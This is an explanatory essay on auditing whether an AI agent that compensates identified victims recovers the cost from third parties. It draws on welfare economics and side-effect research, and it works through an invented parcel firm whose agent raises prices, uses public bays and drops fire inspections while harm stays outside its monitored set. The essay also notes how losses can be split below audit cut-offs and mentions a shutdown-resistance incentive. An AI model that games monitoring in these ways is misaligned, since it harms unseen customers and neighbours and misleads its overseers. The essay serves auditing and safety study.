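# Tracing whether an AI agent paid for compensation by shifting costs onto third parties

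## When paying the victims does not mean that no one lost

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions for a person or firm, such as placing orders, setting prices, booking vehicles and paying bills. Some of those actions hurt people who never agreed to deal with it. One way to limit the damage is a no-one-worse-off constraint, which permits an action only if every affected person ends up at least as well off as under a stated baseline. The baseline is the course of events used for comparison, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal. The constraint allows the agent to cause harm if it fully compensates the people affected. For example, if a new delivery route wakes residents at night, the agent may still use the route if it pays them enough for the lost sleep.

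The residents in that case are identified victims, meaning people whom the agent or its operator has recognised as harmed and has paid. Third parties are everyone else the action affects, except the agent's owner. Cost shifting occurs when the agent recovers the cost of the payment by making third parties worse off, for instance by charging all its customers slightly more. The residents can confirm that they were paid, but a report that no one lost can still be wrong if its author checked only the people who received payments.

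### Compensation that someone pays and compensation that someone could pay

Economists worked on a version of this problem in the 1930s, when they wanted to judge reforms that help some people and hurt others without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) counted a change that benefits some people and harms no one as a gain from any point of view. When a change helps some people and hurts others, he saw no unambiguous way to weigh the gains against the losses. A change of the first kind is now called a Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto.

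Few real reforms meet that standard. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker one, the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. According to the entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought the economist had only to show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landowners and still be better off. He considered whether anyone should actually pay them a political question. Some later writers credited Pareto with an early form of this idea, citing an 1894 article, but Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) reread the article and found that he wanted compensation to count in economic policy only if somebody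 carries it out.

A no-one-worse-off constraint applies the Pareto test, so paying only the people whom the agent has noticed may not satisfy it. Suppose a step saves the owner $5 and costs a stranger $3. The step passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, since the owner could pay the stranger $3 and keep $2, but it breaks the constraint if the owner keeps the whole $5. If the stranger loses $9 instead, the step fails both tests, because the $5 saving can't cover the loss. The receipts from the identified victims would be the same in both cases, since the stranger is not one of them.

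If someone did lose, one can still claim that the gains exceeded the losses, but this claim has a known weakness. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky constructed a case with two people and two goods in which a move from one allocation to another passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, and so does the move back. Each time, the person who gains could compensate the one who loses. Scitovsky called this an "absurd result". It can arise when relative prices change between the two situations. If those prices stay the same, as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains, one can add up gains and losses in money without contradiction. A few cents on a parcel will hardly produce a reversal worth worrying about, but an agent that reprices a large part of a market might.

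### How the cost reaches other people

The most direct way for the agent to shift the cost is through prices, by charging its customers a little more or paying its suppliers a little less. Economists call a gain or loss that reaches people only through prices a pecuniary effect, and they disagree about when such a loss should count as a harm. Under a rule that every affected person must end up at least as well off, a customer who pays more for the same service seems at first to have a complaint.

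A second route is through shared resources, such as roads, public parking, clean air, quiet, and the staff time of a public office. When a firm stops paying for something private and uses the shared version, that version becomes more crowded or worn for everyone else, and no invoice records the difference. The remaining route is deferred risk, where the firm saves money now by accepting a possible future loss. Skipped maintenance is the usual example. The saving appears in this year's accounts, while the loss may come years later or never, and it falls on whoever is exposed to it at the time.

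*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates two of these routes with an agent that places a harmful order after relying on a vendor's page. The order changes the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue, a manufacturer's cash and, if the item matters for safety, the risk that workers bear. None of these parties took part in the decision to let the agent buy things. The rival loses through the market, and the workers carry the deferred risk. The usual remedy for harm to outsiders is to make the responsible party bear it through liability or regulation, which works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor. Here five things together produce the order: the page, the retrieval system that let it in, the model that followed it, the authority that allowed the purchase, and a review cycle slow enough for the error to repeat.

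In the same example, the agent made forty bad orders before anyone looked, whereas a clerk who misreads a page makes one. Repetition also matters for cost shifting, because an agent that applies a pricing rule to every sale can collect a substantial sum in amounts too small for any customer to bother querying.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) places such losses in the theory of fair division. That theory usually concerns who gets the goods, but it can also cover who gets the "bads", meaning undesirable outcomes, externalities and risks. The paper's examples include the carbon footprint of running AI agents and the local consequences of what agents do for their users. It helps to view compensation in the same way, because a payment to victims moves their loss to whoever funds it, and the check is to find out who that was.

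### Floors that protect only the people on the list

An exact statement of a rule of this kind for AI systems comes from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Their subject is alignment, the fitting of a model's behaviour to human preferences, in the case where the humans disagree. They consider N people and a model that has to choose between two options many times over. A list of numbers, θₙ, represents what person n cares about, feature by feature. A second list, ψ, which they call the model's impact, summarises everything the model does across all its choices. Person n's welfare is the product θₙ · ψ, on a scale where zero is what she would get from a model that chose at random between the two options. What they call harm-bounded alignment is then the solution to this problem:

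maximise Σ wₙ (θₙ · ψ) over the feasible impacts ψ, subject to θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for each of the N people.

Here wₙ is the weight the designer gives person n, and bₙ is her welfare floor. If every floor is zero, none of the N people ends up worse off than under the random model. Random choice would be an odd baseline for a firm that already has customers and neighbours, but the designer can set the floors differently. One alternative that Wojtowicz and colleagues list lets each person lose at most a fixed fraction of the best welfare she could have had.

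They also prove that imposing floors produces the same model as imposing none but giving each person n the weight wₙ + ηₙ, where ηₙ is positive only for people whose floor binds. In a test on the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model responses, the method that maximises total welfare harmed some annotators, as did standard training from pooled human feedback. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare was lower, and it dropped further as the floors tightened.

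The floors cover only the N people whose preferences went into the calculation. Anyone else has no weight, floor or supplement in the formula. In kidney allocation, one of the test domains, the floors protect the people who supplied the choices between options, so a patient waiting for a kidney has a floor only if she was one of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that in standard training, who enters the labelling pool already determines whose preferences carry weight, and they leave open who should decide that. They also acknowledge that if the features omit something a person in the group cares about, the guarantee does not extend to it.

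Their designer maximises the welfare of the N people and makes no payments. A firm's agent maximises its owner's gain and can pay. To adapt the problem, let G(a) be the owner's gain from action a before any compensation, let M be the set of people whose welfare the agent monitors, and let Lᵢ(a) be the loss in dollars that the action causes person i relative to the baseline, or zero if she loses nothing. The agent chooses an action and a payment tᵢ to each monitored person:

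maximise G(a) − Σ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ Lᵢ(a) for every i in M.

The cheapest way to satisfy the floors is to pay each monitored person exactly her loss. Putting tᵢ = Lᵢ(a) into the first expression turns the problem into

maximise G(a) − Σ Lᵢ(a), with the sum running over M only.

If M contains everyone, the agent acts only when the owner's gain exceeds everyone's combined losses, and every loser gets paid, so any profitable action is a Pareto improvement. If one person is left out of M, her loss drops out of the sum. In the earlier example, a step saves the owner $5 and costs a stranger $9. If the stranger is in M, the step is worth $5 − $9 = −$4 to the owner, and the agent doesn't take it. If the stranger is outside M, the step is worth $5 and the agent takes it. It would do the same if the stranger lost $900, because her loss isn't part of what it maximises.

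Setting floors for only some people can cause more harm than setting none. Suppose the agent must pick one of two ways to save money. Option A saves the owner $6 and costs a monitored person $2. Option B saves the owner $5 and costs an unmonitored person $9. Without floors, the agent picks A because it saves more, and the monitored person loses $2. If the agent must compensate the monitored person, A saves the owner only $4 after the payment, so the agent picks B. The unmonitored person then loses $9, while the agent's records show no harm to anyone it monitors.

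### Why an optimiser reaches the people who are not on it

Ordinary optimisation can lead an agent to exploit strangers even if nobody built it to look for them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so at the margin more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum there.

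The proof supposes that an attribute missing from the objective is still above its minimum at the final state. The robot could then lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective mentions. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the old one was not final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving missing attributes to their minimum need not be bad. A further theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Roughly, when the acceptable states form a bounded set and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimisation pushes the person's utility below any given level. They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but put only the first two into its objective. Overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly.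 It ended in a loss for every pair of attributes they tried in the objective.

In the model, the attributes all matter to the one person who built the robot. If we replace them with the welfare of different people, the swap becomes the one that trades a stranger's $9 for the owner's $5. But the robot in the model can trade any attribute for any other, whereas a firm cannot profit from most strangers' losses. It can profit from the losses of people who buy from it, use the same streets, or stand near its equipment, which is why the three routes matter. The theorem also describes optimisation that runs to the end, and real agents stop well short of that. But an agent can find one profitable swap without much optimising power, just by comparing the rent on a yard with the cost of doing without one.

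An agent can harm third parties without being badly designed in any obvious way. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians, which is optimal driving if the objective is travel time. The paper attributes such effects to agents acting on parts of the environment that their models and objectives leave out, and notes that this can happen even when the user shares the objective and it is legitimate. An agent may also register an effect without classifying it as unwelcome. For example, a firm's agent could have complete data on where its vans park but no entry for the drivers who can no longer stop there.

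Including everyone in M would close this gap only if the agent also measures the losses properly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism of the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model that Neth made this year. Neth argued that the model covers only objectives that leave out attributes, while an objective can respond to every attribute and still be too simple. In the dollar example, an agent that counts the stranger but records her $9 loss as $4 calculates a net gain of $1 and goes ahead.

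In the simplest model by Cross and colleagues, researchers approve an agent if its values disagree with human values on no more than a set share of all possible states. If humans rate no state as perfect, tolerating disagreement on just one state is enough to approve an agent that drives human value to its minimum. In their example, a railway junction has four possible switch settings, and the agent values three of them exactly as humans do but gives the top mark to the fourth, which causes a collision. The result doesn't estimate how often training would produce such an agent. But an account of losses could fail in the same way, because even if it is right about almost every option, the agent will pick the one it gets wrong if that option is the most profitable.

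Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimises, for example by having it choose from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the person can gain, at least in theory, if she regularly revises the robot's objective. A firm can do the equivalent by adding people to M as their losses are discovered, but someone has to look for those losses.

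### A parcel firm

In an invented example, an AI agent runs a parcel firm, and the owner has told it to increase profit without making anyone worse off. The agent moves part of the work to a night schedule, which disturbs the households near the depot. It compensates the households and makes three other changes in the same month.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parcels a year | 500,000, at $6 each |
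| Customers | 20,000 |
| Owner's saving from the night schedule | $28,000 a year, fixed |
| Loss to 40 households near the depot | $500 each a year, $20,000 in all |
| Payment to those households | 4.8 cents a parcel: $600 each, $24,000 in all |
| Price, same month | up 3 cents a parcel |
| Vans, same month | moved from a rented yard to public loading bays, saving the owner $5,000 a year |
| Fire inspections, same month | stopped, saving the owner $4,000 a year |

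Each household loses $500 and receives $600, so each is $100 ahead. An agent that followed the formula above exactly would have paid 4 cents a parcel, or $500 per household, which just meets the floor. The extra $100 may be a margin for households whose loss exceeds the estimate. An outsider could fairly read it as care for the 40 households, but it has no bearing on anyone else.

The agent could easily have satisfied the constraint. Suppose it had paid the same $24,000 as a lump sum out of the $28,000 saving and changed nothing else. The owner would keep $4,000. The households would receive $24,000 against a loss of $20,000, leaving them $4,000 better off in total. Neither the fixed saving nor a lump-sum payment changes the cost of carrying one more parcel, so the firm would have no reason to change its price and customers would be unaffected. A payment of 4.8 cents on every parcel does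 change that cost, and the firm may pass some of it on to customers. The vans would still be in the yard and the inspectors would still come. The lump sum would have been a Pareto improvement, because the owner and the households would both gain and no third party would be affected.

What the agent did instead pays its owner more. The cuts to the yard and the inspections alone raise the owner's gain from $4,000 to $13,000 a year, before counting any effect of the higher price. The monitored set M contains 40 households and leaves out the 20,000 customers, the other drivers who use the loading bays, and the people who would be in or near the depot if it caught fire. The agent therefore had a reason to make the two cuts however much they harmed those people, and no reason to find out how large the harm was.

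The timing is only suggestive, because the yard's landlord may have been about to end the lease anyway, and every carrier in town may have raised its prices that month.

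## Choosing the baseline and deciding whose losses count

If the landlord was about to end the yard lease anyway, the agent isn't fully to blame for moving the vans. Any claim that no one ended up worse off compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so the auditor, whoever judges the claim, must choose that baseline before measuring losses. She must also decide whether a customer who pays a few cents more has suffered a relevant kind of loss, and whether a loss can be too small to count.

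### Four baselines for the parcel firm

Researchers in AI safety have studied baselines because they want agents that finish a task without doing damage along the way, for example by knocking over a vase while crossing a room. Nobody can list every object the agent must leave alone, so they subtract a general penalty from its reward:

reward for the task − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state)

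β sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues traced some kinds of bad behaviour to the choice of baseline and others to how distance is measured. An auditor faces the same choice of baseline, even though she isn't training an agent. Three of the four candidates below come from this research.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, here the firm in the month before the night schedule. With this baseline, the auditor attributes to the agent everything that has changed since: the noise, the whole 3 cents, the vans in the loading bays and the missing inspections. She doesn't need to estimate what would have happened otherwise. But all natural change then counts as the agent's doing, a drawback noted in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a test environment for side effects. If fuel prices rose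 and every carrier in town added 3 cents, the auditor would still blame the agent. Conversely, if fuel prices fell and other carriers cut their prices, an agent that held its price at $6 would look harmless, even if the firm would normally have passed the saving on.

A starting-state baseline also gives an agent a reason to stop people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. Agents penalized for any option lost since the start took the dish off the belt, because letting the person eat it would remove the options that involved the dish.

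The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person still eats the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Likewise, a price rise caused by higher fuel costs is not attributed to the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a baseline describes what happens by default, which need not be good. Bad outcomes that would have happened anyway are not the agent's side effects.

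It is less clear what doing nothing means for an agent that runs a firm. Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of both papers, said on the podcast AXRP that this is one obstacle to using such methods outside toy environments. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driving system does nothing. If the parcel agent did nothing, no parcels would move. Compared with that, even a price rise of a dollar would leave a customer no worse off as long as she would rather pay it than go without delivery. The auditor should instead suppose that the firm had carried on as before, with day shifts, the rented yard, regular inspections and its usual way of setting prices. The auditor then counts the noise, the missing inspections and any part of the 3 cents that would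 not have come anyway against the agent. The vans count too, unless the firm would have lost the yard and used the bays anyway.

With a stepwise baseline, the auditor leaves all the agent's earlier actions in place and supposes only that it skipped the latest one. If she applies this month by month, she attributes the noise, the higher price and the parked vans to the agent only in the month they begin, because by the next month they are part of the baseline. If the firm still carries 500,000 parcels a year, spread evenly, the price rise brings in $15,000 a year, but only the first month's $1,250 appears in the account. The added fire risk from the missing inspections may not appear at all, since a fire at the depot is unlikely in the month they stop.

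The last candidate, the owner-pays baseline, is specific to compensation. It is the lump-sum alternative described earlier, in which the night schedule goes ahead but the owner bears the payment and changes nothing else. Comparing against it cancels out the noise, which occurs in both cases, and leaves the changes through which the owner may have recovered the money. But it also cancels out the night schedule's other effects on third parties, such as the drivers who now meet parcel vans at two in the morning. The auditor therefore needs the inaction baseline to find out whether anyone lost, and the owner-pays baseline to find out whether the loss came from recovering the payment.

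The table shows what she charges to the agent in each case.

| Baseline | Noise | Price rise | Vans in the bays | No inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | All of it, whatever the cause | Yes, whatever the cause | Yes |
| Inaction (firm carries on as before) | Yes | The part that would not have come anyway | Yes, unless the firm would have used the bays anyway | Yes |
| Stepwise, month by month | First month only | First month only | First month only | Only if she forecasts the risk |
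| Owner pays from the saving | No | The part that would not have come anyway | Yes, unless the firm would have used the bays anyway | Yes |

Chance makes "what would have happened" ambiguous. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of a person who walks into a room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. If the person would knock it over this time, the agent should not interfere. If not, the agent should avoid breaking the vase itself. The agent's effects should therefore be compared with what would have happened on this occasion, not with an average over the possible outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this comparison into an agent outside a simulation. An auditor can make it more easily because she works after the fact. For example, she can look up whether other carriers raised their prices that month instead of estimating the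 probability that they would.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

An inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another of the 2018 simulations by Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline contains a broken vase, and the agent receives a small penalty for as long as the real vase is intact. The agent therefore scores highest by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and putting the vase back. In the experiments, agents did this whenever rescuing the vase carried any penalty.

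Paying the households is also a form of offsetting, and a welcome one. The 2020 paper distinguishes good offsetting from bad by whether the effect is part of the task. Saving the vase was the purpose of the task, so the agent shouldn't undo it. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, because the open door was only a means of getting out. Noise, similarly, isn't part of the night schedule's purpose. But the parcel agent could also offset in the bad sense. Each household is $100 ahead of the baseline, so a rule that only requires households to be no worse off would let the agent take the $100 back later, perhaps through a surcharge on deliveries to that street. An auditor would miss this if she stopped checking the households after seeing their receipts.

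A stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset. Once the vase is off the belt, the safe vase becomes the baseline, and putting it back counts as damage. This was one reason Krakovna and colleagues favoured this baseline in 2018. The 2020 paper illustrates a gap in it with an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. The vase is still whole when the agent lets go. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing more. The agent is therefore never penalised for breaking it.

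The usual fix is to simulate two futures after each action, with the agent doing nothing further in either. One starts from the world as the action left it, and the other from the world as it would be if the agent had skipped the action. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it lets go. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in their review of this research, *Low-impact agency*, that the forecast must run long enough to include the delayed effects.

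Even a long forecast fails in the case of the open door. Suppose the agent opens a door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless someone closes it. The forecast includes the broken vase, so the agent is charged for it as soon as it opens the door. The broken vase is then part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door, even a moment later. The fire inspections have the same structure. Leaving aside whether a risk counts as a loss before anything burns, suppose the auditor books the expected damage once, when the inspections stop, and then treats an uninspected depot as normal. The agent would gain nothing by bringing the inspectors back, and its account would show no further charge in later years without them.

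Krakovna has since given up the stepwise baseline. The 2020 paper recommends a comparison with inaction from the start and relies on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. An agent rewarded for every moment the vase is whole has no reason to put it back. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage, many tasks have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist shutdown. Krakovna told AXRP that she had no good answer about which baseline is right.

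An auditor has more freedom than the designer of a penalty, because she can record each person's losses and gains separately. She can keep the baseline at the month before the night schedule for the whole period she examines, and credit the agent for whatever it repairs. A fixed baseline becomes less sensible over very long periods. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can hurt people who have since made plans around it. If the landlord has let the yard to someone else, moving the vans back would push out the new tenant.

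### Whether a higher price is a loss

Fixing the baseline doesn't settle whether a customer who pays 3 cents more is worse off in the sense that matters. Most economists approach this with a distinction that Scitovsky drew in a 1954 article, *Two Concepts of External Economies*. Write x₁ for one firm's output and l₁ for its labour, and x₂ and l₂ for those of its neighbour. A technological external effect changes what the firm can produce:

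x₁ = F(l₁, …; x₂, l₂, …)

The same workers turn out more or less because of what the neighbour does. But the firm's profit, P₁, can depend on the neighbour even when its output does not:

P₁ = G(x₁, l₁, …; x₂, l₂, …)

An effect is pecuniary if the neighbour's activity changes only the prices at which the firm buys and sells. The parcel firm's vans have a technological effect on other drivers because the same delivery takes them longer when the bays are full. The extra 3 cents are a pecuniary effect. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) notes that the law requires compensation only for technological effects.

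One argument for treating them differently is that price losses are transfers. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, contrasts a drug company whose toxic waste gives villagers downstream liver damage with a stall whose cheap pears take away a nearby apple seller's income. The dumping is inefficient because the company ignores the harm to the villagers and so makes too many drugs. The cheap pears cause no such inefficiency, because in a perfectly competitive market buyers gain at least as much from a price fall as sellers lose. Likewise, if the parcel customers send as many parcels as before, the extra $15,000 they pay goes to the owner.

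Wilkinson, in *Market harms and market benefits*, gives a related reason why economists tend to leave such losses out. People who suffer from a driver's emissions might gladly pay him to give up a joyride, and everyone could be better off. That doesn't work for a price rise. The customers would have to pay the parcel firm's owner $15,000 to make him give up $15,000, which would leave them no better off.

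Both arguments are about totals, but a no-one-worse-off constraint applies to each person, and a transfer still leaves someone worse off. Endörfer acknowledges that the Pareto standard can't rank the situations before and after a price change. A firm that has moved $15,000 from its customers to its owner could perhaps claim that nothing was wasted, but its customers still lost money.

The losers may also be people who badly need the money. Wilkinson describes Bengal in 1943, where hoarding, panic buying and speculation pushed the price of rice beyond what the poorest could afford. Some 3 million people died in the famine, although the province had just produced its largest rice crop to date. A price rise can also help the poor. Wilkinson estimates that for each extra $10 someone spends on quinoa, other consumers lose at least $13.90 and growers in Peru and Bolivia, who are typically poorer,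 gain the same amount.

Philosophers disagree about whether people do wrong by changing the prices that others face. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, a reply to Endörfer and Wilkinson, argues that neither of them gives a reason for moral concern and that price effects should be left alone. One could accept that and still judge the parcel firm by the stricter rule it has adopted and claims to have kept.

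The losses and gains also probably don't always cancel. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that price effects generally don't cancel out when information is imperfect or when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't insure or borrow against everything that might happen to them. A price change can then further limit what someone can do, and the gain on the other side of the trade may not make up for it. In their general model of such cases, Kilenthong and Townsend define a pecuniary externality by this feature, a binding constraint that contains a price. Collateral is a standard example. If the goods a borrower has pledged fall in price, he can borrow less, and he may have to abandon a project worth more than the buyers of those goods saved. *Value, Externalities, and the Boundaries of the Market* (2020) likewise argues that some price effects cause larger losses than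 gains.

Paying 75 cents more a year will hardly push a parcel customer to a credit limit, but a small supplier could reach one if the agent had recovered its money by paying suppliers less. The parcel firm is evidently not in a perfectly competitive market, where a firm that alone raised its price would lose all its customers. If some customers respond to the higher price by sending fewer parcels, they lose something that nobody gains, and an estimate of the price loss has to include it.

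### Separating cost shifting from ordinary competition

Counting every price loss would forbid most of what firms do. Suppose the agent had used the $28,000 saving to cut its price by 3 cents. Customers would gain $15,000, but a rival carrier would lose business or have to match the cut, and under this rule the agent would owe it compensation. Wilkinson quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of an inventor whose cheap machine-made lace reduces the value of the lace in someone else's cupboard. Thomson thought the inventor clearly infringes no right.

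In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick makes a more general argument. He asks how a voluntary transfer between two people could give a third party a claim to part of what changed hands, if the third party had no claim to it before. On this view, the rival has no complaint when customers go elsewhere. Nozick allows an exception, based on Locke, for deals such as those that would let one person acquire all the drinking water. Hausman (1992) discusses these passages in *When Jack and Jill Make a Deal*. He thinks that theories of natural rights and welfare economics both go wrong by treating spillovers as exceptional, when nearly everything people do affects outsiders. Nozick also calls a choice voluntary as long as nobody violated a right in narrowing the alternatives. Hausman replies that this assumes the point in dispute, that there is no injustice without a violation of rights.

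Wilkinson accepts that competing is not wrong when the stakes are low, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same to the winner. A rival carrier that loses a few parcels meets all three conditions. The parcel firm's customers meet the first two but only loosely meet the third, because they weren't trying to take business from anyone, although they would surely switch if a cheaper carrier appeared.

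A narrower rule, which counts a price loss only if it finances the compensation, suits the constraint better. The auditor can apply it using the owner-pays baseline, by asking whether the price would have changed if the owner had borne the payment himself. The rule excludes the rival's loss from a price cut, because the cut doesn't finance the compensation. It counts the customers' losses to the extent that the payment of 4.8 cents on each parcel caused the price increase.

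The yard's landlord is a harder case. He loses $5,000 a year in rent until he finds another tenant, and saving that $5,000 helps the owner as much as any other saving of the same size. But the firm would have saved money by moving to free loading bays even if it had owed the households nothing, so the payment probably didn't cause the move. If so, the landlord's loss is the ordinary loss of a supplier whose customer leaves, and the rule excludes it. The other drivers' lost time counts either way, because it isn't a price effect.

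The rule can treat similar customers differently. An agent that already charges the most profitable price can't recover a lump sum by charging more, so it passes. An agent that had kept its price low and raises it to pay the households fails, even if its customers still pay less than the first agent's customers.

Nozick's book also contains an objection to counting the customers' losses at all. In a passage that Hausman quotes, Nozick says it would be fairest, if feasible, for those who benefit from flights, ultimately the passengers, to bear the cost of airport noise. By the same reasoning, people who send parcels should pay for the noise at the depot. In the parcel example, however, the $28,000 saving from the night schedule goes to the owner, so he is the obvious beneficiary. If the schedule also brought customers faster delivery, the auditor would set that gain against the 3 cents. Even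 where users ought to pay, the firm should say that they paid for the noise their parcels cause, rather than claim that no one is worse off.

### Losses too small to notice

The average customer sends 25 parcels a year, so the price rise costs her 75 cents a year. An auditor who ignores losses of less than $1 a person would find that no customer lost anything, and would miss $15,000 in losses a year. In general, if the cut-off is c dollars a person, an agent can take almost n × c dollars from n people before the auditor records any loss. For 20,000 customers and a $1 cut-off, that is nearly $20,000, most of what the firm paid the households. If the cut-off applied to each decision separately, the agent could take that amount each time.

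Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a well-known case against ignoring small effects. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times, and although the victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, he ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects don't count, none of these "harmless torturers" acts wrongly. Parfit thought that absurd, and concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts.

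The parcel firm's case is simpler in one respect, because a single agent takes the whole $15,000, so the auditor doesn't have to combine the acts of different people. It is also much milder, since each customer loses only a trifling amount. Parfit's story is a closer match if many firms behave like this one. A thousand such firms, each taking 75 cents a year from the same customers, would cost each customer $750 a year, more than the $500 each household lost to the noise. Auditors using a $1 cut-off would still clear every firm.

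Yet without a cut-off nobody could satisfy the constraint, because every van that leaves the depot holds someone up at a junction for a second or two. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem with impact penalties. In a world where small actions change many things, an agent that predicts all the changes is penalized heavily for almost anything it does, so it may do nothing. One partial remedy they discuss is to describe the world in less detail. For example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop need not model each customer separately.

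Endörfer's definition of market harms covers only severe losses of welfare, so a loss of 75 cents would not qualify. But he is asking when the state may interfere with people's conduct, and a loss must be more serious to justify that than to contradict a firm's claim that it left no one worse off. There are also practical reasons for a cut-off. Sending a customer 75 cents may cost more than 75 cents, and no auditor could detect a change of that size in one person's finances.

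The $15,000 still belongs in the account. The auditor can estimate it from the number of parcels the firm carried and the size of the price rise. She can apply the cut-off to the total a decision takes from everyone over the whole period, and treat related decisions as one so that the agent can't split a large charge into small ones. A delay of a few seconds at a junction would then normally fall below the cut-off, though perhaps not if the vans caused it thousands of times a day. The price rise would still count even if the firm never found a sensible way to return 75 cents to each customer.

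## Listing the ways an agent can recover what it paid

The auditor of the parcel firm can include the $15,000 in her accounting because the example lists the price rise. In a real audit, she would start with only the receipts from 40 households, the firm's claim that no one lost, and an agent that makes thousands of small decisions a month. The agent might have recovered the $24,000 without raising the price. She therefore needs a list of places the money could have come from and, for each place, a record that would look different if the agent had taken money from there.

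### Seven places to look

The first way an agent can recover what it paid is through customer prices. It can increase what customers pay without changing the price list by withdrawing a discount, adding a surcharge or raising the minimum order. The auditor should therefore check what customers actually paid for each sale.

An agent can also pay its suppliers less, or pay them later. A firm that buys $600,000 of goods a year and starts paying 30 days later is in effect borrowing about $49,000 from its suppliers without interest, although no price has changed. An agent can likewise ask workers to do more for the same pay.

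If neither prices nor terms have changed, customers may be getting less for their money. For a parcel firm, that would mean later deliveries or more crushed boxes. The agent can also pay compensation to the people whose cases everyone is watching and ignore other customers' requests. The refund ledger won't show this, because unanswered requests never produce an entry, so the auditor has to compare the number of requests received with the number of payments made.

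The vans and the fire inspections were examples of shared resources and maintenance. Dropping an insurance policy makes it more likely that people injured in a fire get nothing, because the firm may not have the money to pay them, but it doesn't make the fire itself more likely, as cutting maintenance does. Spending a reserve fund set aside for claims has the same effect as dropping insurance.

| Route | Who loses | Record that would show it |
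|---|---|---|
| Customer prices | Customers | Amount paid on each sale, including surcharges and lost discounts |
| Supplier terms | Suppliers and workers | Purchase orders, payment dates, rotas, messages to suppliers |
| Product quality | Customers | Delivery times, damage and return rates, product specifications |
| Refused claims | Claimants whom few people notice | Incoming requests set against payments made |
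| Shared resources | Other users | Cancelled leases, vehicle locations, complaints to the city |
| Maintenance | Whoever is near when something fails | Inspection dates, work orders, service contracts |
| Insurance and reserves | People with future claims on the firm | Policy limits, deductibles, balance of the reserve fund |

### What agents have done in simulated shops

Researchers have watched AI agents use several of these routes, though only in simulations. In *Vending-Bench 2*, built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds wholesalers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, and unhappy customers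 write to demand refunds. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

The instructions tell the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The results therefore show how models behave when only money counts, and a firm shouldn't instruct an agent that way under a no-one-worse-off constraint. The score also gives a model a reason to delay costs until after the last day. But the business only buys and sells snacks, so the game is weak evidence of whether a model would skip an inspection or let an insurance policy lapse.

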